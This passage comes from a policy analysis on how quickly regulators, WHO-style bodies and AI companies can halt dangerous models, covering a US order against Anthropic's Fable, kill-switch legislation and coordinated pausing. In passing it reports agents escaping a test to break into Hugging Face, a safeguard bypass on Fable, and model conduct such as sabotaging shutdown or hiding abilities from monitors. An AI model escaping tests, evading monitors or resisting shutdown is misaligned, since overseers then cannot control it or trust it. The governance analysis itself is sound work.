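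Officials told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). An official told Axios that the government had singled out Anthropic because no other model on the market exceeded Mythos's level. Kessler denied that the department had acted based on a phone call. He said it had evaluated the risk itself, and pointed to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

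These are serious reasons for acting quickly. If the bypass gave the public the full hacking ability of Mythos, attackers could have used it every day officials spent checking the evidence. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used it, but the basis for this suspicion was unclear. Anthropic says officials never raised the suspicion with the company.

Anthropic thought the bypass was minor. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such a flaw would stop nearly all new releases across the industry, since no company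 can make its safeguards perfect.

Anthropic later found that all eight other models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code that Fable had produced. Anthropic had shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

Anthropic wanted its models back, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat its tests, and the government has not published comparable evidence. If attackers could do the same work with other models, blocking Fable prevented little harm. The official who said no other model was as dangerous was comparing the models' overall abilities, while Anthropic was comparing what each could do with Amazon's technique. The government's case therefore depends on whether the technique, or a variation of it, could have exposed more of those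 abilities. Anthropic says it did not expose any that were unique to Mythos. But a few minor examples can't rule out a worse one, and officials may have had evidence they could not publish.

The government also had more warning of the release than its haste suggests. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of its plans several times and met no objection. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it days before the launch.

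### What the speed cost

Lutnick's letter did not give Anthropic specific details of the security concern, and the public could not read it until Bloomberg published it four days later. Without the evidence, Anthropic could not know exactly what it had to fix, and outsiders could not judge whether the order was proportionate. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that this secrecy is normal for is-informed letters. But earlier letters typically concerned sales to particular companies, while this one affected a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

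The reported 90 minutes also gave Anthropic too little time to repair the models, so it could comply only by withdrawing them. Security experts told the Financial Times that fixing this type of problem would take weeks.

The order affected many people who posed no threat. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because it kept allied governments from using the models for cyber defence. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, and Rozenshtein notes that controls of this kind could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said the order could also make AI companies less open with the government about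 their models.

The government took 18 days to lift the order, compared with roughly one day between the warning and the letter. In that time, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, Anthropic was hardly negligent in its original safeguards, though it might not have fixed the weakness as quickly without the order.

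The letter has also affected later releases. A June 2 executive order had invited developers to share frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release, but it was voluntary and did not let officials stop a launch. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that process. On June 26, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports this restriction. When companies comply before an order is issued, there is no order date to record, and often no public record of how long officials deliberated.

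In its statement on the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a process would probably take longer than a day.

### European and British powers

The European Union has a slower and more formal procedure for taking a model off the market. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate the model, and then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Before making that request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments instead. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever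 is higher.

This procedure gives a developer several chances to answer the evidence, an opportunity Anthropic did not have in June. But the AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission to finish an evaluation or decide on a recall. It also exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission could halt public access in Europe but not the training of an unreleased model.

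Developers face tighter deadlines than the Commission. The AI Act requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act, turns this into days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. A company that has signed must send a first report within

- two days of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
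- five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days of a death; or
- 15 days of other serious harm, for example to health or property.

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The first deadline, of five days, starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Had it applied to the Hugging Face break-in, it would have started on July 20, when OpenAI discovered the connection, nine days after its agents first obtained confidential data on July 11.

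In the United Kingdom, one proposal would let the government shut down data centres in an AI emergency. A shutdown could stop training, internal use and public access at once, because all three need computers. It could also stop unrelated services in the same building, and it would not help if the developer's computers were abroad. Officials would need to know which data centres were running the model and whether the developer could quickly move it elsewhere.

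The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would require large data centres to give first notice of a serious cyber incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. It would also let ministers give binding directions to the companies it regulates when a threat to their systems endangers national security, but it sets no deadline for ministers to decide whether to do so.

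The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers broad emergency powers but limits how long they can use them without Parliament's approval. Emergency regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. The US export order had no such limit. A rule like the UK's would let a government halt AI development quickly on weak evidence but require a stronger case to keep the halt in place.

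### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

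California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. But the act does not let state officials order a halt, so it sets no deadline for deciding on one. A developer could wait until the 15th day to report an incident and keep running the model in the meantime.

SB 53 also gives the state information before an incident happens, by requiring large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. GM had to report more often after its ignition-switch recall, sending its regulator a list of unresolved safety issues every month. The SB 53 summaries may also leave out warnings that a developer has not finished assessing.

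As first passed by legislators, New York's RAISE Act barred developers from deploying a frontier model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Changes agreed with Governor Hochul removed that ban. The amended law sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and lets the state penalise developers for late or false reporting, but it does not let the state halt training, internal use or public access.

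Congress could override both states' deadlines. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. On November 19, Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, published a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal standard. By late November, the sponsors had not published the revised text.

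### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the US government explicit power to order AI systems offline. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The details here come from the sponsors' July 13 draft (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

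The bill would apply to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, that the company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this would exclude a new model with no revenue the year before, such as Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its release. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and could close this gap by treating successive models as one technology.

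Within the same 90 days, the department would write rules requiring companies to be able to stop a system from answering, end users' access and shut it down. After an incident, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The company reports a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
2. The Secretary of Homeland Security determines whether such an incident has occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.
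3. The secretary may order the company to take action proportionate to the incident, up to a shutdown. The company must also preserve the model's weights and records and confirm that it has carried out the order.
4. The company can petition the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours. The order stays in force in the meantime.
5. The secretary has five days to answer. If no answer comes, the petition fails.
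6. The company can ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days of receiving it.

The company has a deadline for reporting an incident, but the secretary has no deadline until after ordering a shutdown. Suppose a company discovers an incident on March 1 and reports it on March 16. The secretary consults the two other officials and orders a shutdown on April 10, 25 days after the report, but could have taken six months without missing a deadline. The company then has until April 12 to petition, the secretary must answer by April 17 at the latest, and the company has until June 9 to go to court.

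The draft requires consultation with the other two officials but not their consent, so neither could veto the order, though they could delay it by asking for more evidence. A petition to the secretary would not suspend the order, but the draft has no such rule for a court challenge, so judges could presumably pause it.

#### What counts as an incident

Under the bill, the secretary could order a halt only after a covered incident had occurred, not just because a model appeared dangerous. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include some events that need not harm anyone, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor.

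The bill excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it. Without this exclusion, a company that found a model hiding its abilities in a test might have to report it and risk a shutdown. That risk would discourage testing. But much of the earliest evidence of danger comes from tests, and under the exclusion the secretary could not act on that evidence alone.

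*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the June suspension and the July break-in, but as drafted it might not cover either. The evidence against Fable came from Amazon's researchers trying to bypass its safeguards, and people using a model to find software flaws is not clearly an incident under the bill's definition. The break-in began inside a structured test, which the bill excludes. The government could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on the test's tasks. The sponsors could avoid this argument by adding that the exclusion ends when a system affects anyone outside the test.

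The listed actions all concern running a model, not training one. The secretary could probably stop a released system from operating inside the company as well as in public, because "shut down" is broad. Stopping the training of a successor would be harder to justify, especially if the company had not yet offered the successor to anyone.

#### Penalties and prospects

A company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. That is about 11% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If a shutdown put most of that revenue at risk, the fine alone might not persuade a company to obey. But the government could also ask a court to enforce the order, and few companies would want to defy it openly after a serious incident.

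Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, after which someone would have to reintroduce it. His chances may be better in the new Congress, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18 and will control the House.

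The Senate has been discussing a power that would apply earlier, before a model is released. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that negotiators were drafting a bill to let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Deliberation would delay the launch instead of prolonging public exposure, although internal use could continue. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. Other federal proposals would limit the pace of AI development itself.

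### Time to report and time to decide

| Law or proposal | Status | Time to report an incident | Time for officials to decide on a halt | Power to stop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Used in June 2026 | None set | No limit | Not used for this |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Enforceable since August 2026; the code is voluntary | 2 to 15 days under the code | No limit | No |
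| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No power to halt | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | 72 hours | No power to halt | No |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | As introduced, November 2025 | 24 hours, then 72 hours for a fuller report | No limit | Not explicit |
| UK data centre shutdown power | Proposed | Not its purpose | None known | Yes, indirectly |
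| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee in late November 2026 | 15 days | No limit on the order; 5 days to answer a petition | Not explicit |

Legislators have some reason to treat companies and officials differently. A company usually knows when it discovered an incident and can describe it before understanding it fully. An official who must decide within a few days may have to rely on the company's account.

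Congress could instead ask the secretary for a provisional decision, as companies could ask their executives for one. The AI Kill Switch Act could give the secretary five days after a company reports an incident to order a halt or record a reason for not ordering one. The longest lawful delay would then be 20 days from the company's discovery of the incident. The company would have 15 of those days to report, and if Congress adopted New York's 72-hour reporting deadline instead, the total would fall to eight days.

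## How long WHO emergency committees take

On May 17, 2026, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda, 12 days after WHO received the first alert. The same official took 350 days to declare an international emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the same part of the DRC in 2018 and 2019.

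WHO's record is some of the best evidence on how quickly an international AI body might decide, because no existing international arrangement on AI gives anyone a power comparable to declaring a health emergency. Like such a body, WHO has to judge uncertain dangers, and it depends for evidence on governments that may suffer if it acts. But a WHO declaration only determines that an emergency exists and does not order a halt to anything. It comes with advice, for example on screening travellers, which countries can ignore.

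### How WHO declares an emergency

Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, a government that finds a worrying outbreak assesses it with a standard checklist. If the outbreak may be an international emergency, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing the assessment. Many AI deadlines likewise start only once an assessment is finished. WHO can also act on news reports and rumours, but it must first ask the country to verify them, and the country has 24 hours to send a first reply.

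WHO's elected head, the Director-General, can then convene an emergency committee. He chooses its members from a roster of experts, and they should include at least one whom the affected country has nominated. That country can present its views but cannot ask for the meeting to be postponed. The committee considers whether the outbreak

- is extraordinary;
- threatens public health in other countries by spreading across borders; and
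- may require a coordinated international response.

An outbreak that meets all three criteria is a "public health emergency of international concern". The committee only gives advice, and the Director-General alone decides whether to declare an emergency.

Before declaring an international health emergency, the WHO Director-General must consult the affected country. If they agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General needs the emergency committee's views only on what to recommend. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency. The International Health Regulations set no deadline for calling the committee's first meeting or for deciding after it.

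### Five emergencies since 2018

The table shows the time from when WHO or the affected country first reported the outbreak to when the Director-General declared an emergency. The 2024 mpox emergency has two rows because it has two reasonable starting points.

| Outbreak | First report | First meeting | Declaration | Report to meeting | Meeting to declaration | Report to declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
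| Ebola, 2018–19 | Aug 1, 2018 | Oct 17, 2018 | July 17, 2019 | 77 days | 273 days | 350 days |
| COVID-19 | Dec 31, 2019 | Jan 22, 2020 | Jan 30, 2020 | 22 days | 8 days | 30 days |
| Mpox, 2022 | May 7, 2022 | June 23, 2022 | July 23, 2022 | 47 days | 30 days | 77 days |
| Mpox, 2024, from WHO's first bulletin | Nov 23, 2023 | Aug 14, 2024 | Aug 14, 2024 | 265 days | 0 days | 265 days |
| Mpox, 2024, from its spread to new countries | Late July 2024 | Aug 14, 2024 | Aug 14, 2024 | About 3 weeks | 0 days | About 3 weeks |
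| Ebola, 2026 | May 5, 2026 | May 19, 2026 | May 17, 2026 | 14 days | 2 days *before* the meeting | 12 days |

#### Ebola, 2018–19

The WHO's emergency committee on the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo advised against declaring an emergency in October 2018 and again in April and June 2019. Each time, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus accepted its advice. By June the virus had reached Uganda, but the committee's acting chair said that a declaration would bring little benefit and could do a lot of harm. Tedros declared an emergency in July, when the committee changed its advice after a case in Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border. By then, reported cases had risen from a little over 200 at the first meeting to about 2,500.

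#### COVID-19

WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, on December 31, 2019. Its emergency committee met on January 22 and split. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said he needed more information, according to People's Daily Online's *WHO extends emergency talks over coronavirus outbreak, commending China's efforts* (2020), and called the members back the next day. Chinese officials then reported 557 confirmed cases, 17 deaths and some clusters outside Wuhan's province. The committee was still divided, and Tedros declined to declare an emergency, in an announcement quoted in The Star's *WHO says 'too early' to declare outbreak in China a global emergency* (2020).

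A week later the committee agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and Tedros declared an emergency. By then China had 7,711 confirmed cases and 18 other countries had 83 between them, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020). Confirmed cases in China had grown almost fourteenfold in seven days, though wider testing probably accounted for part of the rise.

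The committee met three times for a total of 12 hours and 45 minutes, less than 2% of the 30 days between the first report and the declaration. Declaring an emergency on January 23 would have saved a week, far more than shorter meetings could have.

#### Mpox, 2022 and 2024

The United Kingdom reported a case of mpox to WHO on May 7, 2022. When the emergency committee first met on June 23, 47 countries had reported 3,040 cases, and it advised against declaring an emergency. On July 21, nine members still opposed a declaration and six supported one. Opponents noted that few patients had died, and that nearly all cases were among men who have sex with men and a declaration might stigmatise them. WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus sided with the minority and declared an emergency on July 23, when the count had passed 16,000.

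The 2024 mpox emergency involved a more severe type of the virus. In November 2023, WHO described a surge of this type in the DRC, including its first documented spread through sexual contact. In late July and early August 2024, a new strain appeared in Burundi, Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, none of which had reported mpox before. Tedros announced on August 7 that he would convene a committee, and he declared an emergency on the day the committee met.

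#### Ebola, 2026

The first known patient in the 2026 outbreak fell ill on April 24. On May 5, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness that had killed four health workers within four days (WHO, 2026). A response team investigated on May 13. A local laboratory tested 20 samples with the standard Ebola test and all were negative, but that test cannot detect Bundibugyo virus, the species responsible for this outbreak. The national laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus on May 15.

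Identifying the illness therefore took 10 of the 12 days between the alert and the declaration. AI evaluators could make a similar mistake if they were reassured by a good result from a test that could not detect the danger.

Tedros consulted both governments and declared an emergency before any committee had met. He said no Director-General had done this before, in remarks that WHO (2026) published on May 20. The committee met on May 19 and agreed with him, and he issued formal recommendations on May 22, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Until then, countries had the interim advice he had published with the declaration.

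The speed led to one error. The original declaration listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the DRC's capital, but a second test was negative and WHO corrected the text the same day. The correction did not weaken the argument for declaring an emergency, because Uganda had already confirmed two imported cases.

WHO does not declare an international emergency for every Ebola outbreak. An outbreak in the DRC's Kasai province from September to December 2025 (WHO, 2026) caused 64 cases and ended without a declaration.

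### Why the committees waited

A refusal to declare an emergency is also a decision, and WHO took 77 days to reach its first refusal over Ebola in 2018, 23 days over COVID-19 and 47 days over mpox in 2022. Tedros later reversed all three decisions. The refusal on COVID-19 was probably a mistake even on the evidence available at the time. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in 2021 that the Wuhan outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by January 22, 2020.

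#### Late and partial data

WHO depends heavily on the affected country for data, and that country may have little. In 2026, WHO described a "four-week detection gap" between the first patient's symptoms and laboratory confirmation, though the dates it gave were about three weeks apart. It suggested that health workers had not suspected Ebola, partly because diseases with similar symptoms were circulating. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), a legal analysis, also blames cuts in American aid, which had paid thousands of community health workers who watched for outbreaks.

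Missing data does not fully explain the delay over COVID-19. The committee received new figures on January 23 that made the outbreak look worse, but its members remained divided.

#### A yes-or-no choice

In January 2020, several committee members thought it too early to declare an emergency because of the decision's "restrictive and binary nature", according to WHO (2020). The committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. A panel that reviewed the response to Ebola in West Africa had recommended the same thing in 2015.

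Under the cost-ratio rule, an intermediate alert could come sooner because it is justified at a lower probability of a real emergency. Suppose a needless declaration does 1 unit of harm and failing to declare a real emergency does 4. The committee should then declare when the probability of a real emergency exceeds 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. If a milder alert would do a tenth as much harm when needless and prevent half the harm of a missed emergency, or 2 units, it would be better than doing nothing at any probability above 0.1 / (0.1 + 2), or about 5%. At 10%, the committee should therefore issue the milder alert if that option exists, and otherwise wait.

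#### Fear of restrictions

Declarations can lead other countries to restrict travel and trade, even when WHO advises against it. After the West African outbreak, the 2015 panel found that nearly a quarter of WHO's member states had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not called for. Committee members who expect such restrictions may see a declaration as a punishment for the country that reported the outbreak.

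In 2026, countries again imposed travel restrictions against WHO's advice. In the statement declaring the emergency, WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Tedros advised that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade. Within days the United States barred travellers from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan, according to Völkerrechtsblog, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same countries for 90 days. Völkerrechtsblog argues that blanket bans discourage governments from reporting future outbreaks. If so, such bans delay later emergency declarations.

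#### Unclear criteria

The three criteria for declaring an emergency contain no numerical thresholds. In 2022, fifteen experts reviewed the same mpox data and split nine to six on whether to declare one. In June 2019, the committee on Ebola advised against a declaration, although the definition requires only a risk to other countries and the virus had already crossed a border.

The criteria also do not specify how to treat uncertainty. In January 2020, unanswered questions about how far the virus was spreading helped to justify waiting. In May 2026, Tedros gave uncertainty as one reason for calling the Ebola outbreak extraordinary. The DRC had only eight confirmed cases, but eight of the first 13 samples tested in Kinshasa were positive and there were 246 suspected cases, which pointed to a much larger outbreak. He in effect changed the burden of proof, although the criteria stayed the same.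 Five days later WHO counted 746 suspected cases in the DRC, so his inference about the outbreak's size looks sound.

### What the amended Regulations changed

WHO's member states amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. The best-known change is a new top level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for outbreaks that also threaten to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Tedros decides whether an outbreak qualifies in the same way he decides on an ordinary emergency, and in May 2026 he found that the Ebola outbreak did not.

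In January 2020, the committee asked for an alert level below an international emergency. Governments considered such a level, called an "early action alert", during the negotiations but rejected it. The new, higher level makes no difference to an official who thinks the evidence is too weak for an ordinary declaration.

Other changes encourage earlier sharing of information. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows that "may" became "should" in two provisions. One covers a country keeping WHO informed when it lacks the information to complete its assessment of an outbreak. The other covers WHO sharing what it knows with other governments when a country refuses its help and the risk is serious enough. The amendments did not add a deadline for convening a committee or making a determination.

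The amendments also did not create the shortcut that Tedros used in 2026. The earlier text already told the Director-General to consult the affected country first and, if they agreed, to ask the committee about recommendations. He could have done this in earlier outbreaks if the governments concerned had agreed. A Völkerrechtsblog post describes the declaration as putting the lessons of COVID-19 into practice, which may be true of how Tedros used his existing powers.

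### Why the 2024 committee was quick

WHO declared the 2024 mpox emergency on the day the committee first met, compared with 30 days after the first meeting in 2022. This doesn't necessarily show that WHO had learned to act faster, because it had made same-day declarations before, over swine flu in April 2009 and over a cluster of birth defects linked to Zika virus in February 2016. The 2024 declaration was also slow if counted from WHO's bulletin of November 2023. Tedros called the meeting only after the virus had spread to several new countries, so the committee had an easier question to answer. Counting from the first meeting can therefore make any committee look quick if the official who convenes it waits until the evidence is overwhelming.

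Familiarity with a disease was neither necessary nor sufficient for a quick decision. It may have helped with mpox, which had been an international emergency from July 2022 to May 2023 and for which vaccines existed. But the committee on swine flu also decided quickly in 2009, when that virus was new. Scientists had known Ebola since 1976, and WHO had declared an emergency over it in 2014, yet the committee refused to recommend declaring another three times in 2018 and 2019.

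Regional action is another possible explanation. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, declared a continental emergency on August 13, 2024, one day before WHO. This probably made it harder for WHO's committee to refuse. But Tedros had announced the committee's meeting six days before the regional declaration, so that declaration did not cause him to call it. In 2026, WHO acted first, declaring the Ebola emergency while Africa CDC was still consulting its own experts, according to *Day Zero* (2026), a statement from IPPS, a secretariat that promotes faster development of vaccines and treatments.

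The best evidence of learning is the change in Tedros's decisions over time. He followed his committees' advice from 2018 to 2020, overruled a majority in 2022 and acted before the committee met in 2026. This evidence is imperfect because the outbreaks differed. In 2018 responders had an effective vaccine, and the virus took ten months to reach another country. In 2026 they had no approved vaccine for Bundibugyo virus, which was already in Uganda's capital. Even if Tedros did learn, his successor may not act the same way, since the Regulations do not require it.

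### What an international AI body could take from the record

An AI body would probably decide faster if one official decided and experts only advised. If the mpox committee had held the power to decide in July 2022, WHO would not have declared an emergency, because members opposed it by nine votes to six. But giving one person this power makes the choice of person more important, and governments may be reluctant to trust a single official with a decision that affects their largest companies.

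The 2026 procedure suggests a way to limit that power without losing time. The official could make a provisional determination at once and bring in the experts within two days to confirm or oppose it. For COVID-19 and both mpox emergencies, most of the time leading up to the declaration had passed by the committee's first meeting. A deadline for convening the experts would therefore probably save more time than a deadline for their discussions.

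An intermediate alert would also suit AI. If evidence were too weak to justify a halt, an international body could still ask for outside tests of a model or daily reports from its developer. Developers would have less reason to hide a warning if it led first to more testing rather than a halt.

An AI body would find it harder to get evidence than WHO does, because a developer can keep a worrying test result on its own computers indefinitely, while a government cannot hide a spreading disease for long once patients cross its borders. In 2026, for example, Uganda confirmed its first case in its own laboratory. The AI body would need at least WHO's freedom to consider unofficial reports, such as those from employees or outside testers. WHO must seek verification from the affected country before acting on such reports. A similar duty to check with the developer would be riskier, because the developer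 could use the time to prepare its defence.

WHO's fastest declaration took 12 days, which would be too slow to stop an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. A body with WHO's procedure would be more useful for slower problems, such as the dispute over Anthropic's research threshold.

If an AI body had the same powers as WHO, its declaration would also not stop training, internal use or public access. These would continue until a government or developer ordered a halt. After WHO declared an emergency on January 30, 2020, many governments waited weeks before taking strong measures against COVID-19, and the Independent Panel called February a lost month. If the AI body took 12 days, as WHO did, and a government then took one more, the model would keep running for 13 days after the first report. One day is about as long as the US Commerce Department took in the Fable case after Amazon's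 warning. If the government instead waited a month, as many did in 2020, the total would be about six weeks.

WHO's recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. The Ebola recommendations were still in force in late November 2026, when WHO (2026) updated them after another committee meeting. Polio has been an international emergency since May 2014, and the polio committee met for the 45th time on May 14, 2026 (WHO, *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). The expiry rule has forced WHO to keep reconsidering its advice, although it has not ended that emergency.

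## Agreement between rival companies and between states

A company that wants to stop training a dangerous model may wait to see whether its rivals will stop too. Anthropic wrote in a 2026 essay that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that American competition law might forbid rivals from agreeing to do so.

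Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, because each company has reason to continue even if all would gain by stopping. Governments that fear a foreign rival are in a similar position.

A company that waits for its rivals before halting adds a stage to its decision, because it has to learn which models they have, how dangerous those models are and whether the rivals would stop too. If the company needs 45 days to confirm, escalate and deliberate on its own evidence, and then spends 60 days learning about its rivals, the delay is 105 days. Doing both at once would cut the delay to 60 days, but shortening it further would require faster disclosures from rivals, which a company can speed up less easily than its own tests.

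Fear of losing a lead is a weaker reason to delay a halt when the halt would be short. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2026) puts the catch-up time at around six months. Even on that estimate, a halt to training as long as OpenAI's two-week pause would use up less than a tenth of the lead. Leads between American companies are probably much shorter, so a company may worry more about its American rivals than about China.

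### What Anthropic promises about its competitors

In Appendix A of its policy, Anthropic makes three promises that depend on competitors. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
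| Its close rivals are careful | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A rival has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is much better and that Anthropic could match it at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

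None of these promises requires a delay when a close rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but it remains free to continue.

Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads could have become relevant in November 2026, when the company disclosed that it had met its research threshold. To apply the promise, Anthropic would have needed clear evidence about its rivals' unreleased models. Public releases are a poor guide to these, since a company may already have a model well before releasing it. OpenAI, for instance, had Astra for at least four weeks before its release.

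The evidence also has to cover every competitor. If Anthropic were 90% sure about each of five rivals, and its errors about them were independent, it would be only 59% sure about all five. To be 90% sure about all five, it would have to be about 98% sure about each.

If a rival keeps its progress secret, Anthropic may never have the clear evidence that would oblige it to delay, so missing information favours continuing. The company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

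Anthropic's standard for ending a delay is lower than its standard for starting one. It needs clear evidence to start a delay, but can resume development when it no longer *believes* it has a significant lead. A plausible rumour about a rival's training run could therefore end a delay that took months of research to justify.

An outside evaluator with access to several companies could shorten this stage. The AI Futures Project notes that many developers have begun sharing risk information with METR. With the developers' permission, METR or a similar organisation could tell each one whether any rival had crossed a comparable threshold, without passing on the details.

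### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that one developer's test result should lead the others to stop as well. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and releasing similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
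3. The other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, studies why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume work once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme would halt training and limit public access, and isolating the failed model would end most internal use of it. The developer that finds the danger stops at once, so the time needed to reach agreement delays only the other companies.

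Those companies could still take a long time to decide. Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing a test and which models are "similar", so each company that received a warning would have to decide whether it applied. Suppose four companies decide independently, each taking 30 days on average, with the same chance of deciding on each day until it does. The last would take 30 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 62.5 days on average, about twice the average for a single company.

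The news could reach rivals by email, public announcement or a third party such as a shared auditor. The authors see antitrust advantages in using a third party. An auditor could also speed up the decision by ruling on which models were similar, if the companies had agreed in advance to accept its rulings.

Developers have since carried out parts of the scheme without an agreement. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and paused some training, its rivals checked whether they had had similar incidents. This response resembles the warning in Alaga and Schuett's third step more than the joint halt.

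General appeals have achieved less. Felstead recalls that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asked all laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused.

### Competition law

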